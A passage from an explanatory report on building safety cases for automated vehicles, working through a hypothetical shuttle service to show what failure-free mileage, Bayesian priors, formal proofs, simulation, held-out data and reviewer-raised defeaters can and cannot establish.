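The injury rate for human drivers in Waymo's comparison is two and a half times the rate in the IIHS study, mainly because the definitions, adjustments and locations differ. The two reductions are still almost identical, which is reassuring. An insurance study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

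The evidence that Waymo's vehicles have had fewer injury crashes than ordinary human drivers in these places is therefore strong, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's vehicles had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as the human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

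Waymo states that it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it includes them in the serious-injury category. At the human rate from the IIHS study, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's fleet had been involved in only two, that wouldn't demonstrate an improvement at 95% confidence, because a fleet at the human rate would have two or fewer 6% of the time.

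Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't complete their test, which requires no deaths and an unchanging vehicle. Waymo combines miles from many software and hardware releases because splitting the data would weaken the statistics. It uses a separate safety framework and safety case to judge whether each new release is ready. A good fleet record supports a claim about the company's vehicles over the whole period, but is weaker evidence about the newest release.

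Small groups of crashes leave a lot of uncertainty too. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. For crashes with cyclists, the rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with either a large improvement or a shift of risk onto cyclists. Waymo's longer record gives stronger evidence of an improvement, with 9 cyclist injury crashes where the human rate would give 65. A shuttle company with a separate limit on pedestrian injuries should expect to wait much longer to learn whether it meets that limit than whether it meets its overall limit.

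Empty vehicles also make the injury comparison look better. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe crashes across all operators and found that 28% of the driverless ones involved an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones. Among driverless vehicles with passengers, the figure was 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty vehicles, and that its crashes with airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This makes occupancy an unlikely explanation for most of the reduction in its crash rate. The argument is less useful to a shuttle company, since its vehicles will be full of passengers, some of them standing.

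All these comparisons are with ordinary human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this benchmark doesn't make a deployment "safe", and that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied. The shuttle company can't use Waymo's miles as evidence for its own software.

### Adding what the company knew before the test

The zero-failure bound depends only on the distance driven and the number of failures, so it would be the same for a carefully engineered shuttle and a hastily built one with the same record. Bayesian inference can also use other evidence, such as how the shuttle was engineered. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as failure-free kilometres accumulate. The result is a probability that the failure rate is below the limit, whereas the classical bound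 gives only how rarely a fleet with a rate above the limit would have produced the same record.

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and assessors rarely have evidence that detailed. They often choose a mathematically convenient distribution instead. An unjustified feature of that distribution can determine the result when there are few or no failures to correct it.

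Zhao and colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states only a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than ε, an ambitious engineering goal, and a lower bound on the rate any real vehicle could achieve. Many priors fit those statements, and CBI uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the rate is at most the claimed limit p.

With no failures, the worst prior puts all its weight on two rates. It puts θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 - θ just above p, where the vehicle misses the limit by a hair. A much worse vehicle would soon crash and reveal itself, so a marginal one is the hardest to rule out by driving. After n clean miles, the final confidence is at least:

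θe^(-εn) / (θe^(-εn) + (1 - θ)e^(-pn))

Suppose p is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal, ε, is a tenth of that. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the system meets the goal needs about 76 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than p. The classical calculation requires 275 million. With 50% prior confidence, the assessor needs about 300 million miles, more than the classical calculation requires. The two methods require the same distance when prior confidence is about 56%.

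The shuttle's limit is one injury collision per million kilometres, and its goal is one per ten million. A prior confidence (θ) of 0.9 that the shuttle meets the goal reduces the required test distance from 3.0 million km to about 830,000 km. The test would still take 277 days, three times as long as a software release stays in use.

The reduction in required driving comes entirely from the prior. If the company raised θ from 0.90 to 0.95, the formula would require no driving at all, because the company would already have 95% confidence before testing began. A reviewer should therefore examine the argument for θ at least as closely as the driving record.

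Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can check by established methods. For the shuttle, this might be a separate braking channel that stops the vehicle whenever something is too close. But if the company can find only ten comparable systems, and nine of them had no dangerous faults, the true proportion could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. If the company cautiously used 0.61 for θ, it would need about 2.8 million km of driving and would have saved almost none.

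CBI is also conservative once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after 43 deaths, showing a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with the classical method and 79 billion with CBI, even with a θ of 0.9. A vehicle as safe as the assessor hoped would hardly ever have caused those deaths, so they count heavily against the prior. No distance can establish a rate below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is that low.

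A prior is conservative only with respect to a particular calculation. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst-case prior from one calculation in the other gives an answer that is too optimistic.

### Conditions that the arithmetic depends on

All these distances assume that the software doesn't change, test conditions resemble those in service, collisions are independent, and the company learns of every collision. These assumptions never all hold on a public road. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, defends doing the calculation anyway, because a claim that fails even under the best possible conditions is clearly overoptimistic. If a claim passes, the company still has to justify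 the assumptions.

Software changes are the most obvious problem for a fleet that updates every 90 days. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a first approximation if an unchanging safety subsystem keeps the overall risk stable while the rest of the software evolves. The shuttle company could make that argument if its braking channel stays the same and prevents most injuries. It would also need to check that the new driving software doesn't create situations the braking channel can't handle.

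A failure-free trial gives weaker evidence about conditions the shuttles rarely encountered. If only 2% of the trial distance passes the school at opening and closing time, then 3.0 million km without an injury collision include just 60,000 km in those conditions, which support an upper bound no lower than one injury collision per 20,000 km there. The overall bound is correct for the trial's mix of driving, but it is misleading if the shuttles spend more of their time near the school once the service opens.

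The trial must also use the system that will run in service. If every shuttle has a safety driver who occasionally takes control, the failure-free kilometres are evidence about the shuttle and driver together. The company can count them towards a supervised service, but for a driverless one it has to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened each time, or collect the kilometres again without a safety driver.

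The shuttles also share software, a map and perhaps a phone network, so one flaw can affect many of them on the same day. Suppose that injury collisions average one per million kilometres but happen in groups of five, once every 5 million km, for instance when low winter sun blinds the same camera on several shuttles. The chance of driving 3.0 million km without a collision is then 55%, rather than the 5% it would be if collisions were independent, so a clean record is hardly evidence of a lower collision rate. Adding vehicles to shorten the trial makes this worse, because 1,000 days with 20 shuttles includes three winters, while 100 days with 200 may include none.

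If the company hears about only half of its injury collisions, 3.0 million kilometres with none reported support a rate of two per million instead of one. The vehicle's log might not record a bruised hip that a passenger complains about the next day. In comparisons with human drivers, however, unreported human crashes make the automated fleet look worse, which is why Waymo adjusts for them.

Brief records can also mislead. Jang compared the operators' written descriptions with the coded fields in the federal crash data. In at least 20 of 112 crashes where the coded data recorded an airbag deployment, the description did not mention it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their invented example, it makes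 two errors of each kind in 50,000 decisions. If the log records only that there were four failures, an assessor has to guess how many were of each kind. They prove that even a guess meant to be cautious can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. The shuttle's log should therefore record the kind of each failure and the conditions in which it occurred, from the first day of the trial.

### Reusing evidence from another version or city

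Discarding all the kilometres driven by the previous version after every update would be excessive, particularly if the update only changes the passenger display, but counting them all would be reckless if the company has retrained the pedestrian detector. Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to cases between these extremes. The assessor gives a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method calculates how much further the new version must drive.

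Suppose release 1.0 has completed the 830,000 clean km it needed with a θ of 0.9. The table shows the additional clean distance release 1.1 needs to support the same limit with the same goal.

| Confidence that release 1.1 is no worse | Additional clean distance | Days at 3,000 km a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0 |
| 99% | 240,000 km | 81 |
| 80% | 2.2 million km | 730 |

Even a 1% doubt about the update uses up nearly all of the new release's 90 days. At 80%, release 1.1 needs more driving than release 1.0 did, even though the old record is favourable and the update is probably an improvement. This is because release 1.0 was supported by a direct argument that it met the engineering goal, while the case for release 1.1 depends on a weaker claim that it resembles release 1.0. If the company can make the original argument directly for release 1.1, it may do better to start again.

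Driving release 1.0 further doesn't always reduce the distance required for release 1.1. Once release 1.0 has an extremely good record, the worst case is that it was exceptionally safe and the update made the system less safe, so the required distance starts to rise again.

Justifying a high φ requires evidence about the change itself. The company should show what it changed, which safety functions depend on the changed parts, and that the new release handles every situation in which earlier versions had trouble. A retrained detector can improve on average while getting worse at recognising children in dark coats, so a better average score doesn't justify 99% confidence.

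The same calculation applies when the service moves to a new city with the same software. φ is then the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for this vehicle than the old one. Results can differ widely between cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Before the shuttle company could count any kilometres from its first route towards a second, it would have to compare the junctions, parked vans, weather and pedestrian behaviour on the two routes.

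Evidence can also build up as a service grows. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", where a company starts with a small deployment and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next, somewhat larger one. Two shuttles over a month would cover 9,000 km at the trial's daily rate and be expected to cause 0.009 injury collisions if their collision rate were exactly at the limit. The company needs much less evidence to accept that exposure than to accept years of service with 20 vehicles. It has to set the conditions for each expansion in advance and stop expanding if it doesn't meet them.

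## What proofs, simulation and engineering records can show

Even with a favourable prior, the shuttle company needs 277 days of clean driving to support its claim, but it replaces its software every 90 days. Most of its case therefore has to rest on evidence that doesn't require years of driving. A proof, a simulation and a signed review each support a different statement about the shuttle, usually a narrower one than readers would like.

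### Formal proof

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a model of a system meets a specification. One common method is model checking, in which software works through every state the model can reach. Model checking can find a fault that appears only when three events happen in an unusual order, which road testing would probably miss.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to the design of a robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A supervising controller, the safety wrapper, sits between the navigation software and the motors. In Patrol mode the robot drives at full speed. If the dose exceeds a first threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode and slows the robot down. Above a second threshold it switches to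 Emergency Retrieval mode, and the robot stops and waits for someone to fetch it. The wrapper ignores operator commands in Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes.

The researchers modelled the controllers in RoboChart, a language for robots whose diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning. They wrote eight requirements as assertions for the model checker FDR4, including that the robot visits the waypoints in order and that a low battery ends the mission. FDR4 explored all 209 states of the wrapper model and showed that it is deterministic and never deadlocks (reaches a state with no possible next step).

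The mode-switching assertion shows how narrow a single result can be. It requires the wrapper's next speed command after each radiation reading to be full speed for a safe level, slow for a warning level and zero for a critical one. FDR4 tests this by comparing the sequences of events the model can produce with the permitted ones. A wrapper that froze after receiving a critical reading would pass, because freezing produces no forbidden sequence, so the deadlock check is needed to rule out freezing. The assertion is also untimed. A wrapper that took an hour to stop the robot would satisfy it, so promptness needs a separate assertion.

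A second tool, PRISM, calculates probabilities. The researchers' PRISM model gives each move a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone, and each new waypoint an 8% chance of warning-level radiation and a 2% chance of critical radiation. From these figures, PRISM can calculate the chance of completing the mission or the expected time in Caution mode, but the results are reliable only if the inputs are. A 1% risk on each of four moves gives a 3.9% chance of entering a forbidden zone. If the true risk per move were 3%, the chance would be 11%, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

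The specification can be wrong too. The researchers describe one PRISM property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode, but a reviewer who read only that description would not know that the formula requires something different. It is P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)], where F means "eventually", rad = 1 is warning-level radiation and sw = 1 is Caution mode. This requires every mission to reach a point where the radiation is at warning level and the robot is in Caution mode. Under the model's probabilities, about 63% of missions finish the route without meeting any raised radiation, so even a perfect robot would fail. Yet a mission would pass if the wrapper failed to trigger Caution mode at the first warning but triggered it at the second.

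*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that a formal check can leave, one between the requirement and its formal version, and one between the formal version and the tool that checks it. Proof can sometimes close the second gap, but it generally can't close the first if the requirement is in ordinary language. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to narrow the first gap, in which engineers write requirements in templates of controlled English and software generates the assertions from them. This prevents some translation errors, but not mistakes in the requirement itself, such as a wrong radiation threshold.

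The model can also differ from the physical robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues make assumptions about sensor data and the control loop that monitors running on the robot would check. They plan to add those monitors, and to cover learned components, in future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover a sensor that reads low or a wheel that slips. Their software also regenerates part of the assurance argument whenever someone saves a change to the PRISM properties. This keeps the argument consistent with the model, but the software wouldn't update the argument if a technician fitted a different sensor.

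The shuttle's simple braking channel is a good candidate for proof. A successful proof would show that, in the model of the channel, a stop command always follows within 0.1 seconds when the measured distance falls below the threshold. Because this claim is about measured distance, it doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the sensor misses. It also doesn't cover worn brakes or a threshold that is too short.

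### Scenario tests

Scenario tests run the driving software in chosen situations, on a track or in a simulator. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 driving skills in simulation, and it passed six. A single collision meant failing that skill. The system had no collisions in 50 cases with pedestrians on a marked crossing, each run three times, but it had a collision in 79% of runs with pedestrians crossing elsewhere. A shuttle company that tested only marked crossings could therefore have a perfect record without any evidence of how its software responds to children running out between parked vans.

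No set of tests covers every situation, so the developer needs an argument that the tested situations represent the rest. To test how an automated vehicle responds to cars cutting in, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 real examples from driving data, graded the possible situations by how hard the vehicle would have to brake, and sampled the hard ones most densely. They attach 95% confidence to a pass. This confidence relies on the assumption that software that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and in the cut-in example they set the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case to zero. Their 95% therefore differs in kind from the 95% in a driving trial, because it depends largely on an untested assumption.

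The results give a reason to doubt the assumption. In a separate test, Autoware got stuck at a small roundabout, but only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. A test with the other car slightly further away could have passed. The 150 runs at the marked crossing show that this version avoided a collision in those runs, and any broader claim needs further argument.

To estimate a collision rate from scenario tests, the company also needs to know how often each situation occurs. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) divides the acceptable rate of harm from a type of scenario by how often that scenario occurs. Suppose the shuttle company allows children beside parked vans to account for 0.1 injury collisions per million kilometres, and a shuttle meets this situation once every 10 km. That makes 100,000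 encounters per million kilometres, so at most one encounter in a million may injure someone. By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95% confidence takes three million clean encounters, with speeds, distances and lighting in realistic proportions. An example in the paper has a target of one in ten million, which even ten million clean simulations aren't enough to show.

Most realistic encounters are uneventful, so estimating a crash rate by simulation is slow. Liu and colleagues speed it up with importance sampling, which makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If drivers run a red light on one approach in 10,000, and the simulator raises this to one in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction works only if the assumed natural frequency is right. If drivers really run red lights twice as often, red-light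 running contributes twice as much to the crash rate as estimated.

In about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test route, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, or about once every 330 miles. This is about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. However, the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the true position of every object. The result therefore shows how often this version crashed in this simulated traffic when it had perfect information about its surroundings.

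That is strong evidence that this version isn't ready for the road, since adding perception errors would be unlikely to make it safer. An excellent score under the same conditions would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the cameras could still miss people. The simulation also helped find faults, and Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout problem after the researchers reported it.

### Whether the simulator is credible

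A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality or produce failures that don't. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem false confidence and the second false alarms. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can lead to injuries.

Liu and colleagues checked their simulator by filling it with simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan crash data. The match is close, but they adjust the simulated drivers' errors until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics, so some of the agreement is built in. A correct prediction for a city whose data was not used in the adjustment would be more convincing. The check also concerns how people drive, so it provides no evidence about how a camera would perform in the rain.

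The simulator's credibility therefore depends on its intended use. Keane and colleagues define the accuracy of their airspace model as how closely its output matches recorded data, and its fidelity as how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything relevant is missing. The thresholds for both depend on what the model will be used for. The shuttle company could run the same braking tests on a track and in its simulator. It should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept, and use the simulator only for conditions like those it compared.

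The acceptable difference between a simulator and the real vehicle depends on the safety margin. A shuttle travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 6.9 metres, using the formula v²/2a. If a full shuttle on a wet road manages only 4 m/s², it needs 8.7 metres. A simulator that uses the first figure could show the shuttle stopping one metre short of a child whom the real shuttle would hit. The same error hardly matters in a test of whether the shuttle chooses the correct lane.

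A realistic-looking simulator can still give wrong test results. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% reported some measurement or validation. But only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes. A study that compares only images can't establish that the vehicle would brake at the same moment in simulation and in reality. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) makes a similar point about artificial rain, which may be easy to control and repeat but still needs comparison with real data for the task in question.

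The shuttle's simulator might combine a tyre model from one supplier with a camera model from another, and checking each model separately does not validate the combination. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examines five approaches to assessing credibility and finds that all five assess models individually and rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models. The company should therefore ask for each supplier's report and also validate the assembled simulator. The UN rules on automated driving also address the credibility of test environments.

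Physical tests remain necessary even after proofs and simulation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Engineers checked the arm against 20 requirements using proofs, simulation and a physical test rig. Some requirements that appeared to be met in simulation turned out to conflict with the hardware's limits.

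### Learned components and held-out data

The shuttle's pedestrian detector is a neural network that learned from labelled images, so it has no line-by-line design to compare with a specification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case for such a component. The method has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It produces 34 items of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

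The second stage turns a requirement about the road into one that engineers can test on a model. In the guidance's example, a vehicle 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. One resulting requirement limits any box the network draws around a pedestrian to at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian. A network that drew no boxes would meet this requirement, so a separate one must cover missed pedestrians.

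AMLAS's top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. This argument depends on those requirements being correct, which must be shown in the wider system's safety case. If the shuttle needs to detect pedestrians at 60 metres, a component that perfectly meets a 50-metre requirement is still inadequate.

Engineers usually test a network on held-out data, examples they kept out of training. Suppose the shuttle company holds out 10,000 images, each with one pedestrian, and the detector misses 20 of the pedestrians. The miss rate is 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.12% to 0.31%. This supports a claim about this version of the detector on images drawn in the same way as the test images. The claim depends on the labels being correct, nobody having used the test images to choose between versions, and the images being independent. If the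 10,000 images came from videos of only 200 pedestrians, the interval would be far too narrow.

The average miss rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose 50 of the images show children at dusk and the detector misses five of them, a miss rate of 10%. These images are 0.5% of the test set, so they add only 0.05 percentage points to the average. If children at dusk make up 20% of the pedestrians on a winter afternoon, the same detector's overall miss rate rises to about 2.1%, about ten times the test result. For conditions missing from the test set, such as a child in a carnival costume or a camera mounted 20 cm higher, the 0.2% isn't a reliable guide, even roughly.

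The detector's miss rate per image doesn't give the shuttle's collision rate, because missing a pedestrian in one image may delay braking by only a tenth of a second. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same child in ten consecutive images would be negligible, but a dark coat that hides a child in one image will probably hide them in the next. The company therefore needs to test complete encounters with the detector installed in the shuttle. AMLAS's final stage covers integrating the component and testing the result.

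### Hazard analyses, process records and expert judgement

In a hazard analysis, engineers ask what could happen if each of a system's functions failed, acted too late or acted when it shouldn't. For the shuttle's brakes, this would identify the risks to pedestrians from late braking and to standing passengers from sudden braking. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines and must find their own way back if they lose their signal. The engineers identified hazards ranging from collisions with mine equipment to an explosion, then derived safety requirements and tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulator.

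A completed hazard analysis shows which hazards a particular team found using a particular method. Like a list of scenarios, it needs separate evidence that it is complete, such as a record showing that later testing revealed few new hazards.

Process records show that people did the planned work, such as reviewing code or investigating a failed test. An example argument that Yan and colleagues adapt from the GSN standard includes the claim that the engineers developed the software to the right integrity level. That claim is about process, and a careful team can follow a good process and still build the wrong thing. But other evidence often depends on these records. Without a record linking a test report to release 1.0, the company can't show that it tested the software now running in its shuttles.

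Expert judgement is most useful where data are scarce, for example on whether daily cleaning will keep road salt off the sensors. It shows that a named person, having seen certain evidence, considers the cleaning sufficient. Its weight depends on the person's experience and on how similar judgements turned out. The company should collect opinions separately before the experts meet, because five signatures after a meeting may represent one person's view. Experts reviewing a hazard list that an AI system drafted may also trust the list too much. Tan cites research showing that both experts and novices over-rely on automation, and that training alone doesn't prevent this.

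### Labelling what each claim depends on

Tan proposes labelling every condition an assurance claim depends on with one of four kinds of support. The scheme is for engineering workflows that use AI, for example to draft the design of an aircraft part, but it also works well for the shuttle.

| Condition in the shuttle's case | Label | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| The modelled braking channel always commands a stop below the threshold distance | Proof | A machine-checked proof |
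| The detector misses no more than about 0.3% of pedestrians in the sampled conditions | Empirical | Held-out test results, with their uncertainty |
| The hazard list has no serious gaps | Engineering assumption | Independent review, comparison with similar services and few new hazards in trials |
| One injury collision per million kilometres is an acceptable limit | Organisational authorisation | A recorded decision by someone with the authority to accept that risk |

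Only proof fully discharges a condition in Tan's scheme. The other three kinds satisfy it with stated evidence, which may later turn out to be inadequate.

Engineers are most likely to overlook the fourth label. No test can satisfy it, because a test can show that the shuttles meet their limit but not that anyone with authority has accepted that limit. A director's signature also can't make the detector more accurate. Tan makes the same distinction for formal specifications, where approval is a recorded act and doesn't prove that the specification captures the requirement.

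Some conditions need to be split before they can be labelled. For example, "A remote assistant responds within 10 seconds" combines an empirical condition about response times with an organisational condition that the operator has authorised enough staff for every shift. A timed exercise with six assistants supports the empirical condition, but provides no evidence that six will be on duty on any given shift.

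The labels make it harder to substitute one kind of support for another. In Tan's case study of an aircraft wing spar, the calculated stresses were favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was stable when engineers divided the part into smaller elements. Tan therefore referred the stress criteria to engineering judgement instead of counting them as passed. The labels don't rank conditions by strength, since a proof about one braking command may matter less to passengers than a good set of road measurements.

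### Why the evidence can't simply be added up

Suppose a company has a proof, a simulation study and a track test, and each would miss 10% of dangerous flaws of a certain kind. If they miss flaws independently, two of them together miss 1%, and all three miss 0.1%. But suppose all three use the same hazard list, and half of each method's misses are due to hazards missing from the list. If the other misses are independent, two methods together miss 5.3% of flaws and all three miss 5.0%. The third method adds almost nothing, however carefully the company carries it out, because it also misses the flaws that involve unlisted hazards.

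Common causes can be harder to spot than a shared list. The same people may have labelled both the training and test images, and overlooked children in dark coats in both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant components may depend on the same software, calibration or power supply. The shuttle's braking channel adds much less protection if its sensor and the main camera lose power together. The mine drone project included a dependent-failure analysis, which looks for causes that could defeat several safeguards at once. The company could do the same for its evidence by listing the data, people, tools and assumptions behind each item.

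Agreement between AI models is especially easy to double-count as evidence. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different companies. Three models that review the hazard list and find no gaps may all have missed the same gap.

Dependence has a different effect when a claim needs several conditions to hold at once. Suppose the collision claim depends on five conditions, each with a 95% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77%. If the company doesn't know how they are related, it can say only that the chance is between 75% and 95%. Giving the whole claim 95% because each part scored 95% would almost always be overconfident. Tan declines to give a combined score because a proof, an error rate and an authorisation are different kinds of guarantee.

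The company can often learn more by testing a shared assumption than by producing more evidence that relies on it. If the braking proof and the simulator both assume the shuttle brakes at 5 m/s², measuring 4 m/s² on a wet road would be a specific reason to doubt both, known as a defeater. The company would therefore learn more from a morning of braking tests with a fully loaded shuttle than from another million simulated encounters.

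## Checking whether the argument holds

Nobody will find a flaw such as weak braking on a wet road unless someone thinks to test for it. Reviewers are responsible for finding such problems, which is hard because there is so much to read. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions an air traffic control safety case with more than 500 pages and nearly 400 supporting documents.

The GSN standard divides a review into four stages of increasing difficulty. The reviewer identifies the argument, checks its structure for loops and unsupported claims, checks that its wording is clear and complete, and then challenges the reasoning. In a long case, reviewers can spend so much effort identifying the argument that they comment mainly on its presentation.

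### Checking each step

A reviewer can check each step by asking whether all the supporting claims could be true and the conclusion still false. Assurance 2.0, a method devised by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires every step to rule this out. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that if the supporting claims only suggest the conclusion, either the step is a fallacy or a claim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

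They limit authors to a few types of step and usually attach a side-claim stating when the step works. If an author splits the shuttle claim "every hazard is under control" into one claim per hazard, the side-claim is that the list includes every hazard and that the argument also covers combinations of hazards. The author must then support the side-claim or label it an assumption.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what the author wants to conclude. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The count missed planes that hadn't returned because their engines were badly damaged, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines rather than the fuselage. A shuttle's log of near misses has the same flaw if it includes only the pedestrians that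 the shuttle detected.

Evidence should also distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure of this, from wartime codebreaking, is:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

How much evidence E should raise confidence in a claim C depends on the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C). Suppose a shuttle with a good detector passes a daytime test with adult dummies 99% of the time, and one with a bad detector passes 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.1, so a reviewer who was 50% confident that the detector is good should move only to 52% after a pass. If the test instead uses child-sized dummies in dark coats at dusk, and the pass rates are 90% and 10%, the ratio is 9 and a pass should raise the same reviewer's confidence from 50% to 90%.

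Bloomfield and Rushby consider an assurance case finished only when the reviewer is confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. To meet this demanding standard, the reviewer must actively look for doubts.

### Finding and recording defeaters

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument. The affected claim and everything that depends on it then count as unsupported until someone investigates. If the doubt is mistaken, the investigator records why and the claim counts as supported again. If the doubt is correct, the developer must change the argument or the shuttle, or show that the problem is small enough to accept as a residual doubt. A confirmed defeater leaves the company without a good reason to claim, for example, that the shuttle will stop in time on a wet road, although the claim might still be true.

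To accept a residual doubt, the developer must show that the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst consequence, is below a threshold. Small doubts also add up. If each unresolved software warning could add 0.005 injury collisions per million kilometres, ten warnings could use up 5% of the shuttle's limit, and a hundred could use up half.

A defeater register that lists only "braking: closed" won't help the next reviewer. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater. Two team members independently coded 46 papers on assurance cases and related kinds of documentation, and the team derived 16 criteria for a good record. The card groups these under what, why, who, when, where and how. It includes the assumptions behind the doubt, the expertise of whoever raised it, the limits of any fix, and the events that should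 reopen it.

The main example is a drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument relied on several sensors backing one another up, but when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. The card describes a fix that keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, and includes the caveat that some airframes can't have it. It also describes delays of over 1.5 seconds as violating a two-second limit without explaining how, so even a completed card needs to be read critically.

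Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and that filling in a card exposed assumptions the original argument had left out. They demonstrated the cards on the drone and a molecular program, and published twelve more. They haven't yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws.

Good records can also give developers an incentive to pad the list of doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's original manifesto, relates confidence to the number and severity of the doubts, or "defeaters", the developer has dealt with. A company could therefore raise forty trivial doubts, answer them all and look thorough. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and suggest countering it by using outside assessors and drawing doubts from failure records.

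### Three defeaters against the shuttle's claim

Suppose a reviewer asks for the wet-road braking test, and the full shuttle decelerates at only 4 m/s². At 30 km/h it travels 0.8 metres in the 0.1 seconds before the stop command, then another 8.7 metres while braking. It needs 9.5 metres to stop instead of the 7.8 in the design, so the defeater is correct. The company raises the braking channel's threshold to 11 metres, repeats the proof and the track tests, and can then record the defeater as answered. However, a longer threshold means more sudden stops and more falls among standing passengers. The top claim excludes injuries without a collision, so this new doubt belongs under whichever claim covers those injuries.

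The reviewer then points out that the detector missed five of the 50 children in the dusk images. With so few images, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22%. Retraining would take months, and the new release would need its own evidence, so the company narrows the claim by adding "in daylight". It has to define daylight by measured light level, since a thunderstorm can be as dark as dusk. It also has to show that a shuttle can finish safely if the light fades halfway along the route. In December, the service might have to stop soon after school ends. The card should stay on file and be reopened when someone proposes an evening service.

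The last defeater challenges the top claim's 95% confidence. Each release gathers only 270,000 km before the company replaces it. Even if the reviewer accepts 90% prior confidence that the shuttle meets its engineering goal, a clean record over that distance raises confidence in the limit to only 92%. The company has to concede this defeater and can't record it as a residual doubt, because it directly contradicts the top claim. The company could claim 92% and ask whoever agreed to 95% whether that is enough, or open with two shuttles while it gathers more evidence.

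### The case against assurance cases

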